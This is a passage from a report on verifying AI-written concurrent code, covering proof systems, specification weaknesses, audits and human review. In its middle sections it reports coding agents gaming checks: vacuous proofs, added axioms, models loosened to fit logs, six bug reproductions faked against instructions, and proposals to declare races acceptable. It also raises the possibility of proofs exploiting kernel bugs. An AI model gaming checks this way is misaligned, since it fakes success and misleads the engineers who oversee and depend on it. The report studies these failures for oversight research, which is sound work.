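The specifications do not cover adding or removing nodes while the store is running, other configuration changes, recovery from faults, or practical necessities such as logs for operators. Such features often cause trouble. In HashiCorp's Raft library, the bugs that violated liveness were in features that Raft's original TLA+ specification left out. Agarwal and colleagues see no reason IDS would fail with richer specifications, but they have not tried any. Outside key-value stores, they tested only IronFleet's lock, in which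 nodes pass a lock to each other much as in the example above. IDS rebuilt all 15 of the lock's files in Dafny and proved them without changing the specification.

Invariants can also become harder to find as features interact. If a node can leave while a write is on its way to it, every statement about "all nodes" has to specify which nodes count at that moment. However, when the researchers gave IDS notes on how it had solved read-your-writes, it solved the combined specification in three hours instead of five, and for $62 instead of $93. A team might therefore be able to build up to a larger system in stages.

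IDS's guarantee also depends on parts that were not proved correct in the study. Rocq checks a program written in its own language, Gallina. A tool then translates the program into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler turns that into machine code. Other code sends and receives the messages. An error in any of these parts could make the running store break a proved guarantee. Verdi and Chapar relied on similar parts, and most of the bugs Fonseca and colleagues found were in such connecting code. Jepsen or a simulator can test the complete system, so fault injection remains useful after a proof.

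### Proofs about compiled code

Another way to reduce this risk is to prove properties of the compiled program, the instructions that the processor carries out. Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, did this in October 2026 for 123 open-source libraries. All belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by feeding them many generated inputs and watching for crashes.

The researchers turned these tests into statements to prove. A test shows that a library did not crash on particular inputs. The corresponding theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing them all is impossible. Claude wrote the proofs and Rocq's kernel checked them.

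Claude's no-crash proofs took a few weeks and covered 239 test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) puts their length at 180 million lines. Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone undetected for years. Because the tests already existed, nobody had to invent a specification for each library. The theorems are modest, however, since a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

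Google DeepMind attempted stronger properties in November. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. People guided an agent that wrote the specifications in Lean. Other agents then worked on the proofs without supervision, and Lean's kernel checked the results. The proved properties include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages.

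The proofs have about 6.5 million lines, but a reader who trusts Lean needs to examine only the 26,000 lines that contain the specifications and the description of the processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that the proofs cover a program built for the study that uses libsignal for conversations between two people, not the whole library.

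Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that working on compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler. But a mistake in the mathematical description of the processor or of Linux could undermine every proof that uses that description. Keles would like people to name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified".

### Why one thread is easier than two

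The Anthropic proofs treat each program as a single thread, so a value in memory stays the same until the program changes it. Under that assumption, one can prove that each addition to the shared counter in the lost update raises it by exactly 1, but this is false with two threads. Every proof that depends on memory staying the same has this weakness, so a proof about a library does not carry over to an application that calls the library from several threads at once.

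The Signal proofs concern security, which is a different kind of property. Such proofs usually assume an attacker can intercept, delay and reorder messages, so they can cover many orders of events on the network. But an app can keep a conversation secret and still lose data if two of its threads update the stored keys at the same time.

IDS covers more concurrency than the library proofs do, because its proofs hold for every order in which the nodes' messages can arrive. But inside each node, a Gallina function computes a new state from an old one without interference from other threads. This design excludes races between threads within a node, such as the one in HashiCorp's Raft library.

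One method for proving properties of threads that share memory is concurrent separation logic, which the Rocq framework Iris uses. A proof in this logic tracks which thread owns which memory. Each lock has an invariant about the data it protects. The proof can use the invariant once a thread holds the lock, and must show that the thread restores it before releasing the lock. In between, the proof can treat the data as if there were no other threads.

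This would catch the bank-balance race that CONCUR's race detector would miss. Once a thread reads the balance and releases the lock, the proof can no longer rely on the balance being the same. If the thread takes the lock again and subtracts from the old figure, the proof fails at that line. The code has to either hold the lock for the whole operation or read the balance again after retaking the lock.

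Perennial, a system that Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues built on Iris in 2019, extends this approach to programs that can also crash at any moment. Chajed and Nickolai Zeldovich, who both worked on Perennial, have since worked on the new AI proofs, Chajed on AlphaProof Code and Zeldovich on Anthropic's study, so the restriction to one thread is unlikely to come from ignorance of the alternatives. Describing how a processor runs several threads is much more complicated than describing how it runs one, partly because one thread's writes can reach other threads out of order. Kraken, a description of common x64 processors that Lean (2026) presented in June, is also intended for sequential software.

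AI models may already be good enough at individual proofs. On VeruSAGE-Bench, a set of tasks from eight real Verus projects, IDS completed 838 of 849 proofs, compared with 797 for the best earlier system. On tasks from the Linux kernel, it completed 39 of 60, compared with 18. But Agarwal and colleagues describe these tasks as smaller and simpler than building a distributed store. In a program with many threads, someone must also decide which lock protects which data and state an invariant for each lock. An agent that gets one of these wrong may not find out until it tries to prove a function in another file.

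## How can a check pass while the code is wrong?

A checker compares a program or formal model with the properties somebody has written down, under the assumptions and within the limits they chose. A mistake in any of these can let bad code through. Suppose a coding agent has written a replicated store that passes all its checks:

| Mistake | What the store does | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
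| A property is missing | It receives a payment request twice and charges the customer twice. | No property limits how often a request takes effect. |
| A property is wrong | It applies the same write twice, so the lease numbers in its log are 1, 1. | The engineer wrote that the numbers never fall, but meant that they always rise. |
| An assumption is false | It deadlocks when a callback (a function that it runs after finishing a task) calls the store again. | The formal model assumes that callbacks never do this. |
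| The bounds are too small | It always treats two votes as a majority, so a cluster of five nodes can elect two leaders. | The model checker searched only clusters of three nodes, where two votes are a majority. |
| The check is vacuous | It refuses every write. | The property restricts only what happens after a write succeeds. |

The specification for IronFleet, Microsoft's verified replicated service, was missing a property like the one in the table. The code carried out each request exactly once, but the specification did not require this. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when Fonseca and colleagues turned off the code that discards repeated requests, Dafny still accepted the program.

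A property that is too strong usually causes a false alarm, so somebody notices it. In one of the systems that *Specula* covers, an agent wrote an invariant that a network link's two gateways are never both on standby. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, such as when one gateway takes over from the other, and the agent revised the invariant four times to get it right. If the invariant had been too weak, TLC would have reported nothing, and the agent would have had no reason to revise it.

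### A store that refuses every write

Many consistency rules have the form "if P, then Q". For example, if a client has written a value, its next read must return that value or a newer one. Such a rule holds whenever P is false. A store that refuses every write therefore satisfies the example rule in every interleaving, because no client has ever written a value.

A program that does nothing can pass a refinement proof, because the specification usually allows it. Even a liveness property can be too weak. For example, a store that rejects every request still satisfies "every request eventually gets an answer". To rule out such a store, the engineer has to state when it must accept a write.

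Agarwal and colleagues report such a case from the development of Inductive Deductive Synthesis (IDS), the method that wrote key-value stores together with their proofs. An agent wrote a guard (the function that decides whether to accept a write) that always returned false. Rocq correctly accepted the proof, because the theorem was true.

Assumptions that nothing can satisfy have the same effect. In an example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI model had to translate a deliberately false algebra statement into Lean: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model declared x to be a natural number, and because no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, the false statement became provable. A proof about a lock would be just as empty if it assumed that the same thread both held the lock and was still waiting for it.

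### What agents do when passing is the goal

An agent that needs a checker's approval can do the work or find a way to make the task easier. Agarwal and colleagues measured how often this happened by running IDS with and without an automatic audit of finished proofs, three times on each of seven specifications:

| Result | With audit | Without audit |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine proof | 20 | 7 |
| Proof with gaps or added axioms | 0 | 9 |
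| Vacuous proof | 0 | 5 |
| No finished proof | 1 | 0 |

An axiom is a statement that Rocq accepts without proof, so an agent that adds the right one can prove almost anything. The audit is a fixed script, not an AI model. It checks that the agent left no placeholders, added no axioms and did not change the specification. It also looks for five tricks that the researchers had seen in earlier runs, including the guard that refuses every write, a theorem about an empty set of cases, and an update function that discards the data and returns the store to its initial state.

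The audit increased the number of genuine proofs as well as removing bad ones, because IDS sends rejected work back for another attempt. Agents took shortcuts mainly when a genuine proof was hard. Without the audit, five of the six runs on the two simplest specifications produced genuine proofs, compared with two of the 15 runs on the others.

But the audit also determines which proofs count as genuine. If an agent had used a sixth trick that the audit missed, the resulting proof could be among the 20 successes.

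Specula's agents sometimes loosened a formal model to make it fit a program's logs. For example, in Kudu's implementation of Raft, a follower that receives entries from its leader should delete its own later entries only if they conflict with the new ones. The agent's model deleted them every time. This fit the log but also let a delayed message erase entries the cluster had already committed. Specula caught the mistake by running TLC on the loosened model, which violated the invariant that all nodes agree on committed entries.

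An agent could still get past both trace validation and model checking by also weakening the invariants. Specula can't forbid such changes, because some invariants are wrong, so it requires agents to give evidence for each change.

The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to reproduce 39 reported bugs that were false alarms. It correctly concluded that there was no bug in 33 cases, but faked a reproduction in the other six by putting the running system directly into an illegal state, which its instructions forbade. Fake reproductions mostly waste engineers' time, but an agent that fakes them might also fake a proof.

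### Accepted programs with nothing to prove

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found in *Verified but Vacuous* that a verifier's approval can mean little. They rebuilt a published method in which an AI model solves a short programming problem in Dafny and a compiler translates the solution into Python. Claude Opus 4.7 made ten attempts at each problem in three benchmarks.

In Dafny, a postcondition states what must be true when a method finishes, such as "the result is the largest number in the list". Vempaty and colleagues counted how many accepted programs had a postcondition, and how many had one that used a definition from the separate specification file:

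| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted by Dafny | Accepted programs with any postcondition | Accepted programs with a postcondition that uses the specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 1,640 | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 2,280 | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 10,550 | 92.2% | 10.6% | 2.3% |

So almost none of the accepted programs were bound to their specifications in this sense. But the last column makes the problem look slightly worse than it is, because a postcondition can be complete without using the specification file. For a method that should double its input, "the result is twice the input" is a complete postcondition. The column before it is better evidence. Nearly 95% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition at all, so Dafny could check properties such as termination but had no general statement about their results to prove.

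Claude probably left out postconditions because of the prompt. Vempaty and colleagues copied the prompt from the original method, and the example program in it has no postcondition. The example lists expected results, but Dafny assumes they are true when it checks the proof and tests them only when the program runs. Claude's programs had the same form. The study therefore doesn't show how often Claude would leave out postconditions if someone asked for them.

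Most of the programs were correct. About 93% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and 77% passed a stricter set. Verification by Dafny added little to what the tests had already shown.

Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, by having it write Rust programs for two benchmarks. VCG rejects any component whose postcondition does not use the specification, but some fully verified programs still failed hidden tests: 124 out of 1,080 (11%) on one benchmark and 229 out of 1,545 (15%) on the other. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but mistakes in the translation to Rust or in the tests could also explain some failures. Emergence AI's *VCG* presents a Python version that labels the parts of a program it could not verify.

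On the second benchmark, 1,316 programs were verified and passed the hidden tests. Only 535 of them (41%) also passed the benchmark's full set of checks, which examine the specification. One of these checks tests whether the postcondition accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Many correct programs therefore seem to have had faulty specifications, which might also have accepted incorrect programs.

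These programs are short and have no concurrency, so the percentages don't tell us how often specifications of concurrent code have the same faults.

### Testing the specification

Each of the available countermeasures detects some of these mistakes and misses others:

| Countermeasure | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the specification | an agent that weakens a property to pass | a property that was too weak from the start |
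| Ban new axioms and placeholders | missing steps and convenient assumptions | a complete proof of an empty statement |
| Mutation testing | a property too weak to notice a deliberate mistake | mistakes unlike those the tool introduces |
| Witness properties | a formal model that never reaches the important situation | a wrong property about that situation |
| A different author or reviewer | misunderstandings and ambiguous requirements | a mistake that both people or AI models make |

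According to Computer Things, Wayne saw Claude 3.7 often respond to a race condition by proposing to declare races acceptable. A locked specification would have prevented this.

Mutation testing makes a small, deliberate change to a program and repeats the check. In the lease design, an engineer could delete the rule that makes the storage server reject old numbers. TLC would then report a violation, which shows that the invariant depends on the rule. If the changed program, or mutant, still passes, either the change did not affect its behaviour or the specification is too weak to detect the difference.

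*MutDafny* (Amaral, 2025) applied 40 kinds of change to 794 real Dafny programs. Amaral examined by hand some of the changed programs that still passed verification and found five weak specifications, or one for every 241 lines of code.

Silva and colleagues extended this work with a tool that can prove a specification is weak by finding an input for which the original program and a surviving mutant give different results. One method was supposed to calculate how many rungs to add to a ladder, but its postcondition required only that the answer not be negative. The original returned 462 for one input, but a mutant that always returned 0 passed the same check.

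The tool can also prove that a specification is strong, which Silva and colleagues define as allowing only one result for each input. In one group of benchmark programs, they proved that 70% of the specifications labelled strong were weak. Their definition does not suit most concurrent code. If two clients ask for a lease at once, either may receive it, so a correct specification must allow both results. Silva and colleagues therefore limit their method to programs that always give the same output for the same input. With concurrent code, an engineer can still create mutants but has to judge whether the extra behaviour is acceptable.

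A witness property describes something that should be possible. *Checking properties*, part of the documentation for the specification language Quint, explains that engineers can search for a witness directly or through an invariant. To use an invariant, the engineer states that the event never happens and expects the check to fail. For the store, the invariant would be "no write ever succeeds", and if it holds, the store is useless.

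Engineers can also use witnesses to discover that a formal model leaves out the cause of a bug. In the original lease design, the invariant "no client writes after its lease expires" fails in three steps: A takes the lease, the lease expires, and A writes. If an engineer has combined the lease check and the write into one action, the invariant holds. The engineer can then conclude that the model excludes the badly timed pause that fencing tokens are supposed to handle.

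Engineers can also test a check by simulating more faults than the design is meant to survive. In a three-node Raft cluster, a committed entry may be on only two nodes. If both lose their disks, the entry is gone, and a check that committed entries survive should fail. If it passes, either the property is too weak or the simulated faults have no effect.

Silva and colleagues' tool looks for contradictory assumptions by adding a statement that is always false to the end of a proof. If Dafny can prove that statement, the assumptions contradict each other. A failed proof doesn't rule out a contradiction, because Dafny may have missed it.

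### A second author

A specification, like a test, can share the code's mistaken assumptions if the same person or AI model wrote both. *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) tested whether using a different model for each helps. One AI model turned the entry requirements for a clinical trial into a Dafny specification. Another wrote a program from the same text without seeing the specification's numerical limits. Dafny then checked the program against the specification.

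When GPT-4.1-mini did both jobs in separate sessions, the results agreed in 59% of the cases that Maji could assess. A newer pair, GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.4-mini, agreed in only 34%. Part of the disagreement arose because one model was prompted to read the text literally and the other to infer its intent. Disagreement still helps a person see which requirements to examine.

Agreement between the two models means less if they are not independent. In an earlier version of the test, Maji gave both models the same list of facts already extracted from the text, and 50 of 52 programs passed at once. Both models would have repeated any mistake in that list. In another case, the second model had not worked anything out for itself. Its program called the specification's definition to get the answer, and Dafny accepted it.

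### Does it matter who wrote the proof?

A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, whether the author was careful, careless or trying to deceive. This is a strong argument for using proofs with AI-written code, since nobody has to work out what the AI model was trying to do. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) makes the related point that oversight looks hopeless if a person has to read everything an AI model writes, but that some fields have other ways to check.

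A proof covers only the properties it states. A data store with a correct proof of consistency could still send a copy of every value to a stranger. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many people wrongly assume formal work can't be sloppy.

A specification that was good enough for human programmers may be too weak for a coding agent, because whoever writes the program decides what it does where the specification leaves its behavior open. IronFleet's developers made their code carry out each request once although their specification did not require it, presumably because they wanted a service that worked. An agent that keeps changing its program until the checker accepts it may have no such aim, and the easiest program to get accepted can be one that refuses every write.

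### The specification bottleneck

Tolmach and Klaus argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. In their example, a queue shared by many threads, someone must decide before the proof can start whether items must leave in the order they arrived, whether each operation must appear to happen all at once, whether the computer can run out of memory, and which steps another thread can interrupt. If those decisions are wrong, even a valid proof is of little use.

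AI models can suggest answers but aren't yet reliable. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals.

The best answer to this argument is that people don't have to write every specification from scratch. Rules such as freedom from deadlock apply to many programs, and standard guarantees such as "a client sees its own earlier writes" apply to many databases. Other teams can reuse the six specifications from the IDS study, for example. Engineers can also test a specification before anyone writes the code. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) describes a system that does this and rejects any specification that fails. The tests can reveal that a specification is too weak.

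But specifications are not always short. Agarwal and colleagues give separate line counts for five of theirs:

| Guarantee | Specification | Program | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | 159 | 76 | 546 |
| Monotonic writes | 158 | 95 | 627 |
| Monotonic reads | 185 | 102 | 961 |
| Causal consistency | 248 | 126 | 3,681 |
| Labelled causal consistency | 268 | 126 | 3,798 |

Each specification is about twice as long as the program, but a reviewer who reads it instead of the program avoids the proof and much of the reasoning about interleavings.

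Reuse also helps less with rules particular to one organisation, such as when a bank may reverse a transfer, because someone at the bank has to decide them. Agarwal and colleagues call specification the largest open problem. They suggest that an agent could question the people who want the software until it has found the ambiguities in their requirements, but they have not yet built one.

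## Can an engineer vouch for code that nobody has read?

If a person approves the specification and a machine checks the program against it, perhaps nobody needs to read the program. Several engineers have built real concurrent systems this way. Marc Brooker of AWS, co-author of *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, has given the most thorough account.

### A lock client and its specification

*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) describes lease client, a library that programs on different computers use to take leases. The library records the leases in one of two Amazon databases, DynamoDB or Aurora DSQL. Brooker spent about three hours on it, and Kiro, AWS's coding agent, worked for about a day. Brooker has not read a line of the implementation but expects it to have fewer bugs for its size than any other code from a 30-year career.

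The specification states the properties the library must have, the assumptions it makes, how the protocol works, and how the two databases should behave. The first property, P1, concerns clients that believe they hold the lease:

valid(c) = holds(c) ∧ now ≤ stamp(c) + holdMax

valid(C) ∧ valid(D) ⇒ C = D

The first line defines when client c treats its lease as valid: it holds the lease, and no more than holdMax has passed since the time recorded in stamp. If the recorded time is 12:00:00 and holdMax is eight seconds, the client stops treating its lease as valid after 12:00:08. The second line requires that no two clients ever treat their leases as valid at the same moment.

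P1 does not prevent a client from checking its lease, pausing, and acting too late. The library's documentation therefore gives programmers a time limit for acting after the check. For data in the same database as the lease, the library also offers a fenced write, which does not depend on clocks and is covered by two more properties. P2 requires each new holder to get a higher fencing number than the previous holder. P3 requires every successful fenced write to come from the session that the database lists as the owner at that moment.

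P3 is stronger than the rule in the earlier lease design, where the storage server could accept a late write from client A after client B had taken the lease but before B had written anything. Here the database stores both the lease and the data, so it can check the current owner as it writes. A program that uses the lease to protect a file outside the database still depends on timing.

### What each layer of checks adds

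Every layer in the table can catch some mistake that the others could easily miss. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Layer | How the project uses it | A mistake it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | states the properties and assumptions for people to read | a guarantee that users of the library would misunderstand |
| Safe Rust | bans the language's `unsafe` features from the running code | memory corruption in the code that talks to the databases |
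| Proof of the core | translates the central Rust code into Lean, then proves that it never stops with an error and handles time correctly | a wrong result for one unusual clock value |
| Bounded search | explores 10,198,126 states of a formal model | a design flaw, together with the steps that lead to it |
| Refinement proof | connects the formal model to the translated code | a step that the code takes but the model forbids |
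| Inductive invariants | extend P1 to any number of clients | a design flaw that needs three clients |
| Deterministic simulation | runs the core and the code around it under faults | a faulty retry after a database's reply gets lost |
| Run-time monitoring | checks each simulated run against the formal model | an illegal state that disappears before the test ends |
| Mutation testing | changes the code or model and expects a failure | a check that passes whatever the code does |

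The bounded search covers only two clients and three writes, whereas the proof covers every size. The search is still useful because it returns a counterexample if the design is wrong, which a failed proof does not. The refinement proof connects the model to the core's Rust code, and Brooker uses it to prove P2 and P3.

The core does no input or output. The code that sends requests and waits for replies is outside it, and the simulator is the main check on that code. It forces 15 rare transitions to occur, so a set of runs can't pass just because nothing unusual happened. During these runs, the monitor uses the same Lean code that tests each state in the bounded search. Unlike AWS's PObserve, this monitor works only during tests.

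The project checks that its proofs, model checking and simulations don't pass vacuously. For example, one witness property states that no second session ever takes the lock. The model checker must find a violation of this property, because otherwise the formal model never reaches the situation P2 covers. The project also adds a false condition to the proof and checks that the proof then fails. Ordinary unit tests catch simpler mistakes.

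### What could still be wrong with it

These layers are less independent than their number suggests. If the specification were wrong about what DynamoDB does when two writes arrive together, the formal model, the proofs and the simulated database would all contain the same mistake, so comparing them would not reveal it. Someone would need to test the real database, or know it well, to notice.

The proofs also depend on the tools used to produce them. Brooker names Aeneas, which translates the Rust code into Lean, and cvc5, an automatic solver used in the proof of P1. Brooker thinks more work by the agent could probably remove the need to trust cvc5.

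Lean can have bugs too. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean's developers published two reports on kernel bugs in August 2026. An agent that keeps trying until Lean accepts its proof might exploit such a bug, even by accident. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so engineers can check a proof with several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. Claude wrote one of them and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. That kernel can check all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds, so rechecking a small project takes very little time.

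The low bug density is Brooker's prediction, not a measurement. No bug reports had appeared by early December 2026, but the account of the library was then only days old. The three hours also reflect an expert working on a familiar problem, for which a Java version already existed. An engineer who had never specified a lease might take much longer, or leave out P3.

### A hundred thousand lines of Rust

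Cheng Huang, whose team used AI to find the race in Azure Storage, built a much larger system with weaker guarantees. *Learnings from 100K Lines of Rust with AI* (Huang, 2025) describes this system, a modern version of Azure's Replicated State Library, which keeps copies of data identical for most major Azure services. The new version uses Paxos, a protocol with the same purpose as Raft. Coding agents wrote more than 130,000 lines in about six weeks. Over 65% of those lines are tests, which leaves at most about 45,000 lines for the library itself.

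Huang relied mainly on contracts, which state what must be true before and after a function runs. In Paxos, for example, a contract can require a node that has promised to follow a newer leader to refuse requests from an older one. The function that handles a leader's request to accept a value has 16 contracts. AI models wrote the contracts, and Huang reviewed and refined them. The models then wrote tests for each contract, including some that try large numbers of random inputs. During testing, the program stops as soon as it breaks a contract.

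One AI-written contract exposed a violation of Paxos's safety rules that could have made the copies disagree. It did so only because a test reached the faulty case, and engineers can turn contracts off in the live service to save time. A contract on one function also normally checks only one node's data, whereas agreement is a property of the whole cluster. The project tests agreement using several nodes and injected failures, but Huang describes no proof or exhaustive search of the whole protocol.

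Experts did more than supply the contracts. Jay Lorch of Microsoft Research wrote the original design, which made every part of the protocol simpler, and added a storage component that already had a complete proof. The result shows how quickly agents can implement a good design under close direction. It is weaker evidence about correctness, because Huang gives no count of the bugs found and wrote before the library had gone into production.

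### Datadog's harness

Datadog's engineers call their approach "harness-first engineering". The harness is the set of automatic checks that an agent's code must pass. They developed the approach on redis-rust, a replacement for the data store Redis, before building Helix, the message-streaming system.

Claude Code with Opus 4.5 produced a working redis-rust server within a few hours. It compiled and passed its tests, but Keles and colleagues found that many details were subtly wrong. They added checks one at a time, each because the previous ones had missed something:

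1. A simple table of keys and values ran beside the server, and the harness compared their answers. This caught basic errors but not ones that depended on timing.
2. Deterministic simulation added control over timing and faults, but it needed invariants to check.
3. TLA+ specifications supplied invariants for the parts that copy data between nodes, and a tool called Kani proved some properties within bounds.
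4. A testing framework ran clusters of one, three and five nodes and checked whether their answers were linearizable.
5. A test cluster received the same workload as a cluster running the real Redis.

The last comparison showed that redis-rust used eight times as much memory as Redis. The program allocated a large block of memory at startup to do well on a speed test. Checking the server's answers could not reveal this, because the answers were correct. Once the agent had the measurements, it cut memory use by 87% within minutes, which would bring redis-rust's memory use close to Redis's.

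The harness also caught mistakes agents made while improving working code. In redis-rust, an agent's change reduced processor time but failed the linearizability test. The team's rule is to undo any change that fails. Such checks may be most useful for optimizations, which often remove a lock or a wait that seemed unnecessary. Huang's agents raised the speed of the Paxos library from 23,000 to 300,000 operations a second, partly by avoiding locks, so that project needed the same protection.

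For Helix, people decided what the system was for and which invariants it had to keep, strengthened the simulation tests, set performance targets and approved changes to the architecture. Agents did the rest of the work. Keles and colleagues say that agents produced too many versions too quickly for code review to be the main check. They estimate that the invariants took two to three times as much mental effort as writing the code itself.

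Helix has handled about 10,000 messages a second in Datadog's staging environment, where engineers try software before release. This is a more realistic test than a simulator, but a failure in staging doesn't have the same consequences as one in a live service. Such checks were also difficult before coding agents. Datadog's engineers spent a year building an earlier queueing system, Courier, by hand. According to Anthropic's *How Datadog built a “universal machine tool” for Claude Code*, the hard part was making the interactions between its components observable, testable and verifiable.

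In a follow-up project, Datadog removed people from the process and automated the correctness check as well as the speed test. The rationale is that an agent can try bolder changes if errors can be detected quickly and with little effort. But Keles and colleagues had named strengthening the harness as one of the few jobs left to people. Without people doing that job, a missing invariant is less likely to be added.

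### What an engineer can approve

An engineer who vouches for code might be claiming to understand how it works, to have approved what it must do, or to be able to repair it when it fails. Reading the code carefully used to help with all three. The new methods mainly help engineers approve what the code must do.

Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that code review worked partly because people could read code faster than they could write it. Agents now write code faster than people can read it. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer would need 325 hours, or about eight working weeks, to read Huang's 130,000 lines once, and the agents wrote them in six weeks. A reviewer under that pressure will skim, and skimming is a very poor way to find a race. Metadata's *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026) argues that a reviewer's "LGTM" ("looks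 good to me") marks code as correct even when the reviewer has only glanced at it.

A person can read P2 in a few seconds and decide whether fencing numbers ought to rise. To establish from the code that they do rise, a reviewer would have to find every place that changes the number and consider every order in which those changes could happen. Carefully reviewing a short specification is therefore better oversight than skimming a large change, provided that a machine checks the code against the specification. However, a reviewer who skims the code may notice something that no property mentions, such as code that sends data to an unfamiliar address.

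GitHub and Microsoft Research are trying to build this kind of approval into ordinary development. *PDD Kit* (Lavaee, Philipose and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which a team first agrees on what the software should do. An agent then writes the code and a proof, the Verus tool checks the proof, and tests cover whatever the team can't prove. Before accepting the change, people read a "receipt" instead of every line of code. The prototype's published diagram shows people spending less time on review and more on planning, but its proportions are illustrative, not measured.

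A receipt is only as good as the statements it refers to. Bouchery (2026), in *I No Longer Read My Agents' Code*, similarly trusts specifications written in ordinary language. An agent turns each specification into detailed test cases before it writes the code, and later into a script that runs without an AI model, so no model can make up a passing result. But Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026), in *Escaping the Quicksand*, observe that prose can only be weakly tied to an implementation, because someone has to work out the expected result of each test by hand. Such tests also check only particular examples, so they leave most interleavings untried. Brooker's properties are written in a formal language, so the same statement can be used in a search, a proof and a monitor.

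Approval can also go out of date. Eisele (2026), in *Who Keeps the Spec Honest?*, changed a limit in a shopping-cart program's design from 30 days to 90. The old tests still passed and every requirement was still linked to its test, but nobody had updated the tests with the new limit. An engineer who saw only the passing results would have approved a program that no longer matched its design.

### When the specification and the code have one source

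Verification finds mistakes because someone writes the specification and the program separately, and the check shows where they disagree. The blog Metadata argues that if an AI model derives the program from the specification, the two can almost never disagree, so a wrong specification produces a program that is wrong in the same way.

This claim is right about mistakes in the specification but too strong about mistakes in the code. Even with formal specifications, Codex's best programs in the IDS study failed for three of four guarantees. Agents often write code that doesn't do what its specification requires. A checker can catch those failures, but not a requirement that the engineer has misunderstood.

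One remedy is to ask people about particular cases. PICK, a tool from Brown University, takes several formulas that an AI model has proposed for the same request, looks for situations that some allow and others forbid, and has the user decide which should be allowed. Suppose one formula requires that the lease numbers in a log never fall, and another requires that they always rise. A log containing 1, 1 satisfies only the first. An engineer who would approve either formula at a glance can probably say whether the server should apply the same write twice. The answer is a second, independent statement of what the engineer wants. PICK works on short formulas in restricted languages, so it would help more with single properties than with a whole system.

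### What engineers learn by writing it themselves

People often learn about a design while writing its specification, as the Surfing Complexity blogger did with fencing tokens. If an agent writes the specification and an engineer only approves it, the engineer may lose that benefit.

The loss is greater if nobody reads the code either. In *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, Gavran (2026) says that people don't fully understand the programs AI agents write for them, and gives this as a reason to verify those programs. Verification can provide the missing assurance but not the missing understanding. An engineer could know that P1 holds for any number of clients without knowing why.

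Code review also teaches people in ways that a checker does not. *The End of Code Review*, a 2026 paper, argues that coding agents can now serve every purpose of review at lower cost, including sharing knowledge within a team. Allspaw (2026), in *There is more to code review than (automatable) detection*, replies that an experienced reviewer's "I don't understand this" is itself a finding. The code may be too complex, or its purpose may be unclear. An AI model can process the same code without that confusion, so the team gets no warning. Concurrent code that confuses an expert is a particular concern, because the next person to change it may remove a lock without seeing why it was there.

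Huang's project suggests a way to keep some of this learning. Before writing any code for a feature, the agent questioned Huang about the requirements, which took up most of the time Huang spent on specifications. In one exchange, the agent asked where a new group of nodes should take over in the numbered sequence of decisions and offered four choices, including one in which the old and new groups shared a position. To answer well, an engineer has to think about what happens if both groups try to decide that position.

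But the agent also recommended an answer, and Huang could accept it by typing "yes". An engineer in a hurry can approve a list of recommendations as carelessly as a long code change. PICK's questions are harder to approve carelessly if they come without a suggested answer. None of these accounts measures how well the engineers understood their systems afterwards, so we don't know how much understanding they lost.

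### Repairing it during an outage

Approving a specification does not prepare an engineer to repair a live system. People had to step in during the DynamoDB outage of October 2025, and FuzzingBrain's developers had trouble debugging AI-written code that they did not know well. Osmani notes that teams used to learn how a system fitted together by reading each other's changes, without anyone planning it. A team that stops reading changes will have to learn this some other way.

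A proof can help narrow the search for the cause of a failure. If a fenced write from the wrong session ever succeeded in Brooker's library, P3 would have failed despite its proof. The engineer would suspect the unproved code around the core, the assumptions about the database, or the tools before looking for a mistake in the protocol. If a simulator can reproduce the failure, the engineer can also replay it as often as necessary.

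Many outages don't violate any stated property, though. A service may give correct answers but be too slow or run out of memory, as redis-rust might have. The engineer then needs to know which parts of the program are using the time or memory and what is safe to turn off. An agent may find the cause faster than a person, as Datadog's did with the memory problem. But someone still has to judge whether its fix is safe, and the agent may depend on the failed service.

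Bouchery no longer reads agents' code but still uses static analysis and coding rules to keep it readable for when someone has to. A team can test in advance whether its engineers could then understand the code quickly enough. It can inject a fault into a test system and time how long they take to find the cause, first with the agent and then without it.

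## How much AI-written code could these methods cover?

Brooker's lease client took an expert about three hours. Whether engineers can spend that much time on most AI-written code depends on how much of it there is, how much of it is concurrent and how often it changes.

### How much code AI writes

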